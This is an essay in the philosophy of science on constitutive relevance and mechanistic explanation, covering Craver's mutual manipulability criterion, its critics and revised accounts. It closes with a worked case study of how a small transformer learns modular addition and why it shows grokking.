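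In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, on The Brains Blog, Gualtiero Piccinini defends Craver. He argues that scientists do these experiments all the time, so an argument that they can't must be flawed. He thinks the critics rely on Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, although Craver wrote a separate one for parts and wholes.

Craver wrote a separate definition, but it doesn't seem different enough. In the version Schindler quotes, an intervention on one variable must change the other, "if at all, only via" the change in the first. Krickel makes a similar point in the comments on Piccinini's post. She also finds a practical problem with Woodward's amended definition, which allows an intervention to change a part directly only if the whole depends on that part non-causally. To know that an experiment met this definition, one would already have to know that the part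 was a component, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

Piccinini also denies that there are two routes. When you push a shopping cart, you also push the milk inside it, but you push only once. He says that calling this two causal paths is like giving one person two names. Krickel replies that the number of paths doesn't matter much, because the objection requires only that the push must change both variables and that neither change causes the other.

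Piccinini is right that the experiments are possible. A researcher can touch a worm while recording from ALML, and the result is evidence about how the worm backs up. The critics can accept this. Baumgartner and Casini say that the criterion relies on idealised experiments that are "unrealizable in principle", and touching a worm's head is not one of those experiments. They object to describing the touch as an ideal intervention on the worm's backing up.

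### Which way does the explanation run?

Schindler has a different objection, which would remain even if the interventions were possible. Explanation normally has a direction. The neurons and muscles explain why the worm backs up, but its backing up doesn't explain them. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's 2000 definition, the direction came from the fact that mechanisms produce phenomena and not the reverse. Craver's 2007 book replaced production with a relation that holds in both directions. Schindler objects that if part and whole depend on each other equally, Craver needs another reason why the phenomenon doesn't explain the mechanism.

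Schindler raised this with Craver by email in 2012 and reports that Craver was willing to accept that phenomena might explain mechanisms too. On Craver and Bechtel's own analysis, Hal's playing tennis explains the glucose use in his muscles through ordinary causes between his parts. So although cases like this make the idea sound reasonable, this one doesn't show that constitution explains in both directions.

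Schindler considers a comparison with the ideal gas law. At a fixed volume, we can heat a gas to raise its pressure or raise its pressure to heat it, and in each case the change we make explains the change that follows. A two-way relation can therefore support one-way explanations. Schindler thinks this works for two parts at the same level but not for a part and its whole. Even if making the worm back up changes what ALML does, the backing up is still what we wanted to explain.

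A more promising answer is that the criterion also requires parthood, which has a direction. ALML is part of the worm, but not vice versa. Schindler replies that constitutive relevance can't be both a part-whole relation and a symmetrical one. But a relation can combine a symmetrical condition with one that isn't, as being someone's younger sibling combines being a sibling with being younger. Constitutive relevance could likewise have a direction if mutual manipulability is its only symmetrical condition. However, parthood alone doesn't explain why explanations should run from part to whole. For that, Craver would need something like Ylikoski's argument that systems depend on their parts for their existence.

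Craver can also reply that mutual manipulability is a test for components, not a definition of one. A test can be symmetrical even when the relation it detects is not. For example, a DNA match between a man and a boy can show that one is probably the other's father, but we need their ages to know which one. Schindler agrees that the objection about direction fails if the criterion is only a test, but he doubts that Craver consistently meant it that way. Craver also wanted to clarify what constitutive relevance means and to set standards for good explanations. Craver and colleagues insist that the criterion was always a test.

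Schindler also argues that the test would be redundant. Heart rate seems irrelevant to completing words only because we assume we want a *cognitive* mechanism. If we asked instead why someone can complete words rather than having no mental abilities at all, the heart would be relevant. Schindler concludes that our interests pick out the mechanism and that CR2 adds nothing further.

Our interests determine which phenomenon and which contrast we are asking about, but they rarely determine which parts make the difference. Researchers who wanted to explain how mice learn places still needed knockouts to find out whether NMDA receptors in the dentate gyrus contribute. Craver similarly says that once we have specified the phenomenon, which changes would affect it is an objective matter.

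Calling the criterion a test therefore answers Schindler's objection but not Baumgartner and Gebharter's, because we can't learn anything from a test that requires impossible interventions. Craver and colleagues respond by giving up the claim that a top-down experiment intervenes on the whole with respect to its part.

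## Is constitution a kind of causation?

Touching a worm's head cannot be an ideal intervention on its backing up, but it is an ideal intervention on something else, because the touch is the first event in a process that ends with the worm moving backwards. Craver and colleagues rebuilt the test for components around this point in 2021. They now describe a phenomenon as a process that runs from an *input* (here, the touch) to an *output* (the backward movement), and they look for components among the events in between.

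This removes the conflict with Woodward's theory, because every experiment now relates separate events. The touch causes ALML to fire, and the firing causes the later movement. The firing isn't part of the touch or of the movement, so no part has to cause its whole, and no whole has to cause its part. A phenomenon also no longer has to be the behaviour of an object. There are mechanisms for the erosion of a riverbank and for the blueness of the sky, but Craver and colleagues point out that neither is something an object does, as backing up is something a worm does.

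### Matched interlevel experiments

The new criterion, *matched interlevel experiments*, has four conditions:

- *CR1i:* If an experimenter provides the input while preventing or inhibiting the part's activity, the output changes or doesn't occur.
- *CR1e:* If an experimenter stimulates the part's activity, the output occurs.
- *CR2\*:* If an experimenter provides the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
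- *Matching:* The activity in the CR1i and CR1e experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the CR2\* experiment, and their ranges of values overlap.

The three experiments are the same as before, but each now tests an ordinary causal claim. The inhibitory experiment, silencing ALML and then touching the head, tests whether the firing is a necessary link between touch and movement. The excitatory experiment, passing a current into ALML, tests whether its firing can cause the movement. Recording from ALML during a touch tests whether the touch causes the firing.

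Matching is needed because one word can cover two different activities. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches a worm's head, and the worm turns when an experimenter drives the same neuron at a steady 80 impulses a second. The experimenter might record both results as "activation", but the natural bursts may do nothing to make the worm turn.

The mismatch can also be one of degree. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire fast enough can kill it, because overstimulation is toxic to neurons. But brushing the worm's head with a hair can't kill ALML, because the firing it causes is far below the range that does the damage. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the two results that the firing is a component of a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons. Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague. They have no general account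 of when two activities are of the same kind or when their values overlap.

### Causal betweenness

Researchers can use the four conditions to establish that a part is a component. Craver and colleagues also propose that *causal betweenness* is what makes it one. On their view, a part's activity is constitutively relevant if it lies on the causal process from the phenomenon's input to its output.

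The idea of betweenness goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who tried in 1956 to define it by probabilities. Roughly, B is between A and C if B makes C more likely than A does, and if A makes no further difference to the chance of C once B has happened. Salmon objected that an event can lie between two others while making the outcome less likely. For example, a football might go into the goal off the referee's head. The deflection is between the kick and the goal, even though a ball that hits the referee usually goes somewhere else. Craver and colleagues follow Salmon in requiring a continuous process, in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce C. They leave open what production is, and treat successful manipulations as evidence of it.

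### Two kidneys and a bicycle

Any part that meets all four conditions is a component, but Craver and colleagues give two examples of components that do not meet them all.

A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood plasma. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays normal unless the system is under unusual load. So each kidney fails CR1i, although both were working before the surgery.

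The other example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Pushing the pedals is the input and moving forward is the output. The spindle passes the test, since one can turn it directly and drive the bike. The bracket passes only CR1i, because a bike without it doesn't move forward. It fails CR1e, because nobody can drive a bike along a flat road by stimulating its bracket. A top-down experiment doesn't detect it either, because pedalling doesn't change it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component, and they think every mechanism has parts like it. In the worm, for example, the chemical structure of glutamate has to stay the same while the signal passes, and ALML's existence doesn't depend on anyone touching the head.

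Biologists can also find such components through timing, correlations or anatomy. Anatomy can show, for example, that two neurons don't connect and so can't pass a signal directly. Similarly, someone who knows how a bicycle fits together can see what the bracket is for without an experiment.

### Does the new test do the old job?

Baumgartner and Casini replied in 2025 that the new account abandons both of Craver's 2007 aims, which were to describe a relation different from causation and to separate components from everything else.

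The first point is right about the change, since nobody manipulates the phenomenon in the new experiments. Touching the worm's head changes the input, whereas changing the *relation* between touch and retreat would take something like rewiring its nervous system. The remaining task is to find the causes between two events, and statisticians and philosophers already have well-developed methods for doing that. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that constitutive explanation has become a kind of causal explanation.

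How serious a problem this is depends on whose distinction one wants to keep. Salmon's constitutive explanation was already causal, since it described the causal structure inside an event. It differed from etiological explanation in which part of the causal structure it described. The 2021 account keeps that difference, because the causes of the touch come before the input and the firing of ALML comes after it. But it gives up the stronger claim that the two kinds of explanation rest on different relations. Under Krickel's classification, it turns constitutive explanations into input-output explanations, which she counts as etiological.

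The other complaint is that a merely sufficient test can never show that something is *not* a component, because failing it proves nothing, as the kidneys show. So the test can't exclude the extra blood flow during a mental task, one of the main things Craver wanted to exclude. This matters in the dispute over extended cognition, the idea that tools outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Gillett and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, recommend the revised test for settling such cases. Another philosopher has used it to argue that a wearable holographic display is a component of its user's thinking about the shapes of proteins. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the test is biased here, since it could show that the display is a component but never that it isn't.

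I would separate the test from the thesis, however, and the thesis does distinguish components from non-components. If components are whatever lies causally between input and output, then extra blood flow that makes no difference to the task is not a component. Establishing this only requires a better test than matched interlevel experiments, and Baumgartner and Casini themselves describe one.

### Paths, processes and modulators

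They also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous, and that no reading of it fits the test.

On the *path* reading, a component is any variable on a chain of causes from input to output. The test is then sufficient, but parts of it are unnecessary. CR2\* shows that the input affects the part, and either CR1i or CR1e shows that the part affects the output, so two experiments would be enough. Matching would also be unnecessary, since a path requires only that some value of each variable affects some value of the next.

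The *process* reading also requires that influence can travel the whole way. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose that hair grows only if testosterone falls below a threshold, and that the drug can't lower it that far. There is a path from the drug to testosterone and from testosterone to hair growth, but taking the drug will never make hair grow. The overstimulated neuron has the same structure, and Matching is meant to exclude such cases. Craver and colleagues probably intend the process reading, given what they write about production.

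Baumgartner and Casini built a counterexample to show that the test is not sufficient on this reading. Two things, φ and ω, lie between the input and the output, and each of the four is either on or off. There are also three possible backgrounds, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, of which exactly one holds at any time. Three rules govern the system ("∧" means "and", "∨" means "or", and "↔" means "if and only if"):

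*ω ↔ input*

*φ ↔ δ₁ ∨ (δ₃ ∧ input)*

*output ↔ (δ₁ ∧ ω ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ω)*

The rules amount to this:

| Background | φ is on | The output is on | What an experimenter finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always | When ω and φ are both on | With the input on, switching φ off switches the output off (CR1i) |
| δ₂ | Never, unless someone switches it on | When φ is on | Switching φ on switches the output on (CR1e) |
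| δ₃ | When the input is on | When ω is on | With the input on, φ and the output are both on (CR2\*) |

If the three experiments happen to take place in these three backgrounds, φ passes them all. It also satisfies Matching, since "on" and "off" mean the same throughout. But φ responds to the input only in δ₃, and there the output doesn't depend on φ. No influence passes from the input through φ to the output, so φ is not a component, even though it meets the test's conditions.

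A standard method gives the right answer. The method is to switch the input on and off while keeping the background stable and ω fixed, so that any change in the output must come through φ. In this system, the output doesn't change in any of the three backgrounds. When φ is held off instead, the input does change the output in δ₃, so ω is a component.

The counterexample works against the four conditions as written, but a small change seems to fix them. Craver's 2007 criterion confined both directions of manipulation to the circumstances that the explanation is about, and the 2021 version omits this restriction. If we restore it and require a single background for all the experiments, φ fails at least one experiment in every background. In δ₁, switching φ on without the input does nothing. In δ₂, the input doesn't switch φ on, and in δ₃, switching φ off leaves the output on.

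The drawback of this repair is that researchers rarely keep the background fixed. Those who removed NMDA receptors from CA1 recorded from brain slices in a dish but tested memory in swimming mice. They had to judge from other evidence whether a slice and a mouse differ in ways that matter.

### What to do about the bracket

The bracket can't be a component on either reading. Pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so no causal path runs from the pedals through it, and a process requires such a path. The bracket is like the oxygen in a forest fire started by a match. The match and the oxygen both influence the fire, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there.

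Baumgartner and Casini therefore consider a *modulation* reading, on which a component either lies on the process or affects how the process runs. They think this is incoherent as a reading of causal betweenness, because something that pedalling doesn't affect is not causally between pedalling and anything. Craver and colleagues write that the bracket is part of an event between the pedalling and the moving, namely the turning of the spindle in the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between the two only in space and time, and the weight of the frame is involved in the same events.

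If components include both the links in a process and the conditions that modulate it, then gravity is a component of cycling, and so are mild temperatures and the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. The obvious restriction is to count only modulators that are parts of the bicycle. Baumgartner and Casini argue that Craver and colleagues can't use this restriction, because they blamed the trouble with the old criterion on its reference to a whole object and removed that reference.

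I am not sure this option is closed. The impossible interventions came from trying to manipulate the whole's behaviour with respect to a part, and saying that the bracket is part of the bicycle requires no intervention. But the restriction to parts would include the heart as well as the bracket, and Craver wanted to exclude the heart. The heart is part of the person who completes words from their opening letters, and that person needs a steady heartbeat to do so.

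The verdict matters because many of the parts that scientists care about are like the bracket. The strengthened synapses of a mouse that has learned the maze may not change while it swims to the platform, and the weights of a trained neural network don't change when it answers a question. Anyone who wants to call these components must either accept standing structures as components or say that the component is what the structure does during the task, such as passing on a signal with a certain strength.

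### Constitution as a coupling that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Casini published their own theory in 2017 and defended it again in 2025. It begins with the fact that one can't change a worm's behaviour while leaving all its parts alone, which defeated the original criterion. They propose that constitution consists in this impossibility.

A barometer's needle and a storm have a common cause too, but a finger on the needle can separate them. The coupling between a phenomenon and its components is different because nothing can break it. Baumgartner and Casini call their theory *No De-Coupling*. In it, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if, for some collection of variables that includes the phenomenon, the activity belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

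- *Parthood:* Whenever the activities in the set occur together, they are parts, in space and time, of an occurrence of the phenomenon.
- *Coupling:* Every cause of the phenomenon in the collection is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
- *Minimality:* No activity can be removed from the set without Coupling failing.
- *No De-Coupling:* Coupling still holds however many further variables one adds to the collection.

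For the worm, one would start with a few neurons and muscles and a few causes of backing up, then keep adding causes. If a new cause changed the backing up without changing any of the chosen parts, the set of parts would be wrong. If every attempt to find such a cause failed, one could conclude that nothing breaks the coupling between the parts and the behaviour, and that the parts constitute the behaviour.

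This conclusion is an inference to the best explanation. Constitution explains why the behaviour and the parts always change together. A purely causal model, in which each stimulus happens to affect both, fits the same data but doesn't explain this. So, as Baumgartner and Casini wrote in 2017, no single experiment can decisively establish constitution, even in ideal conditions.

They also argue that the relation isn't causal. Theories of causation normally say that X causes Y if there is something of a certain sort, such as a possible ideal intervention on X that changes Y. No De-Coupling defines constitution by the absence of such an intervention on the phenomenon, which is closer to how Woodward defines causal irrelevance.

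Both kidneys count as components, since each belongs to some minimal set of parts that can't be uncoupled from the regulation of the blood, though perhaps not to the same set. The bracket does not count as a component. Baumgartner and Casini argue that this is because the bracket and the bike's movement are statistically independent and so have no common causes. This can't be right as stated, because a bike with a broken bracket doesn't move. They seem to need two other facts. First, pedalling, the usual cause of the movement, doesn't change the bracket, so any suitable set must contain something else that pedalling does change, such as the spindle. Second, whatever disturbs the movement by way of the bracket will presumably disturb the spindle too, which makes the bracket redundant under Minimality.

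Krickel objected to earlier theories of this type with the example of a hammer blow that stops a car and breaks its windshield. The blow is a common cause of both, but the windshield is not part of the mechanism by which the car drives. Minimality probably answers this objection, since a blow that stops a car also stops its wheels, and the windshield adds nothing beyond the wheels. Another of her objections is harder to answer. If a simple causal model always fits the data, scientists may not have good enough reason to look for an additional relation, and they may never make the inference that the theory attributes to them.

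Baumgartner and Casini say that when other philosophers have applied their theory, as Şerban and Holm do in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, it has been more faithful to practice than mutual manipulability. But the theory makes it hard to exclude non-components. To show that a part is irrelevant, one has to search for a suitable set that contains it and keep failing to find one for long enough to give up. The theory separates components from everything else in principle, as Craver wanted, but showing irrelevance in the laboratory is about as hard as it was under the irrelevance condition of 2007.

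### Krickel's repair and the regularity accounts

Krickel keeps more of the original criterion. She divides the mouse's swim both spatially, into the activities of the mouse's organs, and temporally, into stages of what the whole mouse does. An organ's activity is constitutively relevant to the swim if it is a spatial part of the swim, is caused by some stage of the swim, and causes some stage of the swim.

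If the mouse had entered the pool at a different place, its hippocampus would have done something different a moment later. If the hippocampus had done something different, the mouse would have reached the platform at a different time. The hippocampus therefore qualifies as a component. The stomach normally doesn't, because digestion is unrelated to where the mouse starts or when it arrives. Krickel imagines a mouse with a weak stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, loudly enough to affect its movements. The growling would be a component of that mouse's moving about, though not of moving about in mice generally.

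Each manipulation in this account is causal and possible, since a stage of the swim and a later burst of activity in the hippocampus don't overlap. The account is close to causal betweenness, but Krickel keeps the mouse and so requires a component to be part of something larger. Establishing constitutive relevance then takes two causal relations and a parthood relation, but constitutive relevance is not itself a causal relation. The bracket fails her conditions too, because no stage of an ordinary ride causes the bracket to have its shape.

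Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke analyse constitution using regularities instead of interventions. They start from Mackie's analysis of causes. A short circuit doesn't start a fire by itself, and fires can start without one, but it can be a necessary part of a collection of conditions that together are enough for a fire. Couch and Harbecke say that a component, likewise, is not enough for the phenomenon by itself but is a necessary part of some sufficient collection of parts and activities. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing because it allows for multiple realisation and may help with redundancy. The left kidney could be a necessary part of one sufficient collection and the right kidney of another, even though the body needs only one of them.

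Their own account is about particular events, such as one worm's retreat from one touch, while the regularity accounts are about types. They think the two might be combined, but haven't shown how. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that Krickel's and Harbecke's accounts both make constitution too much like causation to be a distinctly non-causal relation. For the regularity accounts, at least, the difference would have to be that components, unlike causes, are parts of what they explain.

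### Does constitution add anything?

Several philosophers have concluded that the relation Craver described in 2007 was causal all along, or that biologists never needed it. Their arguments differ.

Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that constitutive relevance, as Craver defined it, satisfies Woodward's conditions for causation. Most readers took this as a reason to change Craver's definition. Leuridan instead accepted the result and gave up Lewis's rule against causation between things that overlap. Leuridan still treats causation between part and whole as a different kind from causation between one part and another.

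Totte Harinen also reached a causal conclusion, but by a different argument, in a paper that first appeared in 2014. Peter Menzies had proposed in 2012 that components are causal intermediaries between a mechanism's input and its output. Harinen likewise split the phenomenon into an input and an output, to save Craver's criterion, and the 2021 account follows this suggestion. The top-down experiment manipulates the input, and the bottom-up experiment detects a change in the output. So Harinen, unlike Leuridan, does not need causation between things that overlap.

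Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, argues that Harinen's version trivialises what it was meant to save. If an input causes a component's activity, which causes an output, then all three are on the same level, and the relations among them are the same as those between components. One can name the whole chain X → Y → Z "C" and truly say that Y is part of C and doesn't cause it, but naming the chain doesn't create a new explanation. Weinberger's point is that part-whole relations are easy to find. The weights of a machine's parts explain its total weight, for example, but that has nothing to do with how the machine works.

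Weinberger sees a use for studying the middle of a causal chain. Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure, and its makers suspect that it works better when blood pressure is high. Before deciding whether to develop a second drug to keep blood pressure down, they need to know how much the first drug would lower a patient's cholesterol if the patient's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. If cholesterol wouldn't fall at all, the second drug would cancel the first drug's benefit. So by studying an intermediate cause, we can learn when the first cause will still have its effect. We can use this knowledge without calling blood pressure a component of anything.

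The argument applies directly to the 2021 account, and Baumgartner and Casini complain that Craver and colleagues didn't answer it. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, extends the argument. She argues that experiments on the action potential which meet all the conditions of the new test show that one event mediates between two others, and show nothing more about constitution. She holds that three defences fail once constitution is identified with causal betweenness: distinguishing two types of constitution, claiming that constitutive explanations have a value of their own, and appealing to levels. On her view, mechanistic explanations get their power from careful investigation of causes at many scales.

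Ioannidis and Psillos (2022), in *Constitution versus Causation*, start from biological practice rather than the test. Some components of a mechanism are outside the thing whose behaviour they supposedly constitute, such as the sodium ions around a neuron before an impulse. Some mechanisms can also exist without that thing. Protein synthesis would be an example, since biochemists can run it in a test tube with no living cell. Ioannidis and Psillos conclude that biologists can use the word "mechanism" without committing themselves to a non-causal relation of constitution. These cases show that a mechanism need not fit inside one object, as Craver and colleagues now accept. But the cases don't rule out constitution everywhere, and a worm's retreat still seems to be made up of its components.

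Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, thinks that reducing constitution to causal betweenness implies that multilevel mechanisms have no levels. If a phenomenon is only a chain of events between input and output, and each of those events is only a chain of smaller ones, then only the smallest events remain. There may be no smallest events, and if there are, it is doubtful whether causation applies to them.

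Kistler also rejects a 2020 proposal by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel that a part is a component if some intervention changes the part and the whole at the same moment and directly causes no more than one change on each lower level. Kistler objects that this condition doesn't suit mechanisms whose activities form a chain or run in parallel, and that scientists don't normally record two activities simultaneously in the way it requires.

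Kistler accepts that experiments directly reveal only causes, but denies that the causes are all on one level. On this account, researchers first build a separate causal model for each suspected component, from experiments that stimulate, inhibit or record it. They then merge these models, using what they know about each variable and about where and when things happen. The merged model includes constitution, although no single experiment detected it. This seems a fair description of the research on the worm. Nobody did an experiment to find out that ALML is inside the worm, or that its firing happens during the retreat, but the explanation uses both facts.

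Another reason to doubt that causal betweenness replaces constitution altogether is that it doesn't fit every case. Şerban's analysis works well for sodium entering a neuron, which happens between a shock and the neuron's later release of its chemical messenger. But the separation of charge that makes up the axon's voltage isn't a stage on the way to that voltage. Similarly, the bonds in a glass make it fragile even while it stands in the cupboard, when they don't lie between an input and an output.

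Craver and colleagues can accept this, since they write that understanding the worm takes two kinds of relation, cause to effect and part to whole. They have reduced only *relevance* to causation, the difference between ALML and the worm's gut when the worm retreats from a touch. Weinberger could answer that the charge and the voltage are like the machine and its weight, a case of adding up parts that has no special connection with mechanisms. But the machine's weight usually plays no part in how it works, whereas the axon's voltage controls its channels, so explaining the impulse requires saying what the voltage is made of as well as what causes it to change.

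## A small neural network explained both ways: modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add, like the imaginary one that output 61 when given 27 and 34. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they explained both how the network adds and how it learned to. This is an early result in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of its weights and activations.

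The network adds *modulo 113*, which means that counting starts again from 0 on reaching 113, much as a clock starts again after 12. So 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest, so it could not pass the test by memorising answers.

### How the network adds

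The network is a one-layer *transformer*, a small version of the type of network behind most language models. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and it has four stages:

- The *embedding* replaces each number with a list of 128 values that training has set.
- The *attention layer* brings information about both numbers together at the equals sign. How much it takes from each depends on what the numbers are.
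- The *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) has 512 units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't.
- A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding arranges the numbers around circles. On the circle with *frequency k*, the number *a* is at an angle of *k × a*/113 turns, and the embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. The network relies on five such circles, and their frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are called its *key frequencies*.

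Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and the wrapping at 113 happens by itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network has only the cosines and sines of the angles *A* and *B*, but two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of their sum:

*cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B*

*sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B*

The attention and MLP layers compute these products. The last set of weights then gives each candidate answer, at angle *C*, a score of *cos(A + B − C)*. The score is 1 if *C* is the correct angle and lower otherwise.

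In the sum 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round the circle, at about 70°, because 14 × 50 is 700, which is 22 more than a multiple of 113. By the same calculation, 80 is at about 328°. The cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79 and a sine of 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62, so its angle is about 38°. The number 17 is at exactly the same angle, so it scores 1.

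But 25 scores 0.998 at this frequency, which is too close for comfort. The network solves this by adding up the scores from all five circles:

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

The best wrong answers are 33 and 1, which do equally well. The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

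The components in this explanation are mostly not single neurons. The calculation at frequency 14, for example, is spread over 44 of them.

### Do these parts do the work?

The first evidence is that the patterns are present in the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are at all strong in the embedding, and the later stages use five of those. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. But a pattern can be present without contributing anything, like the extra blood flow during a mental task, so Nanda and colleagues also used *ablation*, removing or replacing parts of the network to see how its output changes.

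They measured the effect on the network's *loss*, which is zero for a network that always gives the right answer with complete confidence. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten patterns of MLP activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency | 0.00000012 |
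| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace the outputs of 433 neurons with values from a formula | 0.00000025 |

The second row is weaker evidence than the third and fourth. Removing frequencies from the scores changes the output directly, so it shows what the output is made of rather than what produced it. The tests in the third and fourth rows change an intermediate stage and let the later weights work as usual. The network does worse than guessing when the ten patterns are removed, but slightly better than before when everything else is removed, so the rest of the activity does not contribute to adding.

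In the test reported in the last row, Nanda and colleagues replaced the output of each of 433 neurons with a value calculated from sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3 per cent, though it would probably have ruined the network if they had been wrong about what the neurons compute.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Training ran for 40,000 *epochs*, or passes through all the training pairs. The network soon got every training pair right while failing on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delay in 2022 and named it *grokking*.

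To find out what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when one keeps only the key frequencies in the scores. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when one removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Removing five frequencies should do little harm to a network that has memorised its answers, and a lot of harm to one that adds on circles. The two measures divide training into three phases:

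- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Excluded loss falls along with ordinary training loss, so the network is learning the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises, so the network's answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. Nothing in its performance shows this, because it still gets the training pairs right and the others wrong.
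- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses what is left of the memorised answers, and the loss on the other pairs suddenly drops.

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had formed most of the mechanism. The memorised solution was interfering with the mechanism until the cleanup.

Nanda and colleagues trace both later phases to *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. A weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the network's errors. They suggest that memorising needs more weight for every additional pair, whereas the circles need the same amount however many pairs there are, so weight decay eventually favours the circles.

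Woodward's test supports this, since the researchers could change one setting and keep the others fixed. Without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs and never generalised. With less weight decay, it generalised later. When they trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs, but when they trained on 60 per cent or more, it generalised immediately. With a modulus of 53, which leaves far fewer pairs to memorise, the network generalised only when they made weight decay five times as strong.

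The two settings explain different contrasts. Weight decay explains why the network learned to add rather than only memorise, and the shortage of data explains why it did so late rather than at once.

### Why the delay?

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) later made the role of weight decay more precise, using a model with only three weights. The model multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that sum to 3 fit this example, including 3, 0 and 0, but only the weights 1, 1 and 1 correctly add every set of three numbers. They also have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit. In training, the model quickly reaches some set of weights that fits, and then weight decay slowly moves it to 1, 1 and 1.

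Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training has these two phases under fairly general conditions when weight decay is weak. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a formula for the length of the delay in linear models. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

*(1 − β)/(ηλ)*

where *λ* is the strength of weight decay, *η* is the size of each training step and *β* is how much of the previous step carries over into the next. Halving weight decay should therefore double the delay. Kim's measurements in modular addition follow this scaling.

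These results explain why a network's weights shrink slowly after it has fitted the training data. They explain grokking only if the solution with smaller weights is also the one that generalises, which depends on the task. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, they used this account to predict two new effects, and confirmed both. In *ungrokking*, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In *semi-grokking*, a network generalises late and only partly.

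Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues got the same delayed generalisation with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which generalisation can also come late without weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports Manir and Rupa's finding that too much weight decay stops a network from forming the representation it needs.

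The phases may also differ between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler network, without attention, trained on 75 per cent of the pairs for a modulus of 23. The paper reports that this network already contained a rough version of the circle method when it had only memorised its training pairs, because the frequencies grew in every neuron from the start. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency from each neuron. The total size of the weights was still growing when this network began to generalise, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it fell throughout circuit formation.

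### What each explanation leaves open

The account of how the network adds would be the same whatever its history, as with the fragile glass. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Andrey Gromov worked out a solution of this general kind for a simpler network, so someone could even have typed in the weights by hand. The algorithm therefore doesn't explain why training found it.

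By contrast, the training record (the pairs, the settings and the loss at every epoch) can show when the network became able to add and which settings made the difference, but not how it adds.

In practice, the etiological explanation also depended on the constitutive one. Nanda and colleagues could analyse the finished network without knowing how it had developed, but they had to know its key frequencies before they could identify the circuit formation phase, because both of their measures use those frequencies. Their account of that phase resembles Ylikoski's explanations of development, in which a causal process links one set of capacities and components to another.

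The algorithm leaves open why the network uses these five frequencies, since others would also work. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each ended up with three or four key frequencies, and no two had the same set.

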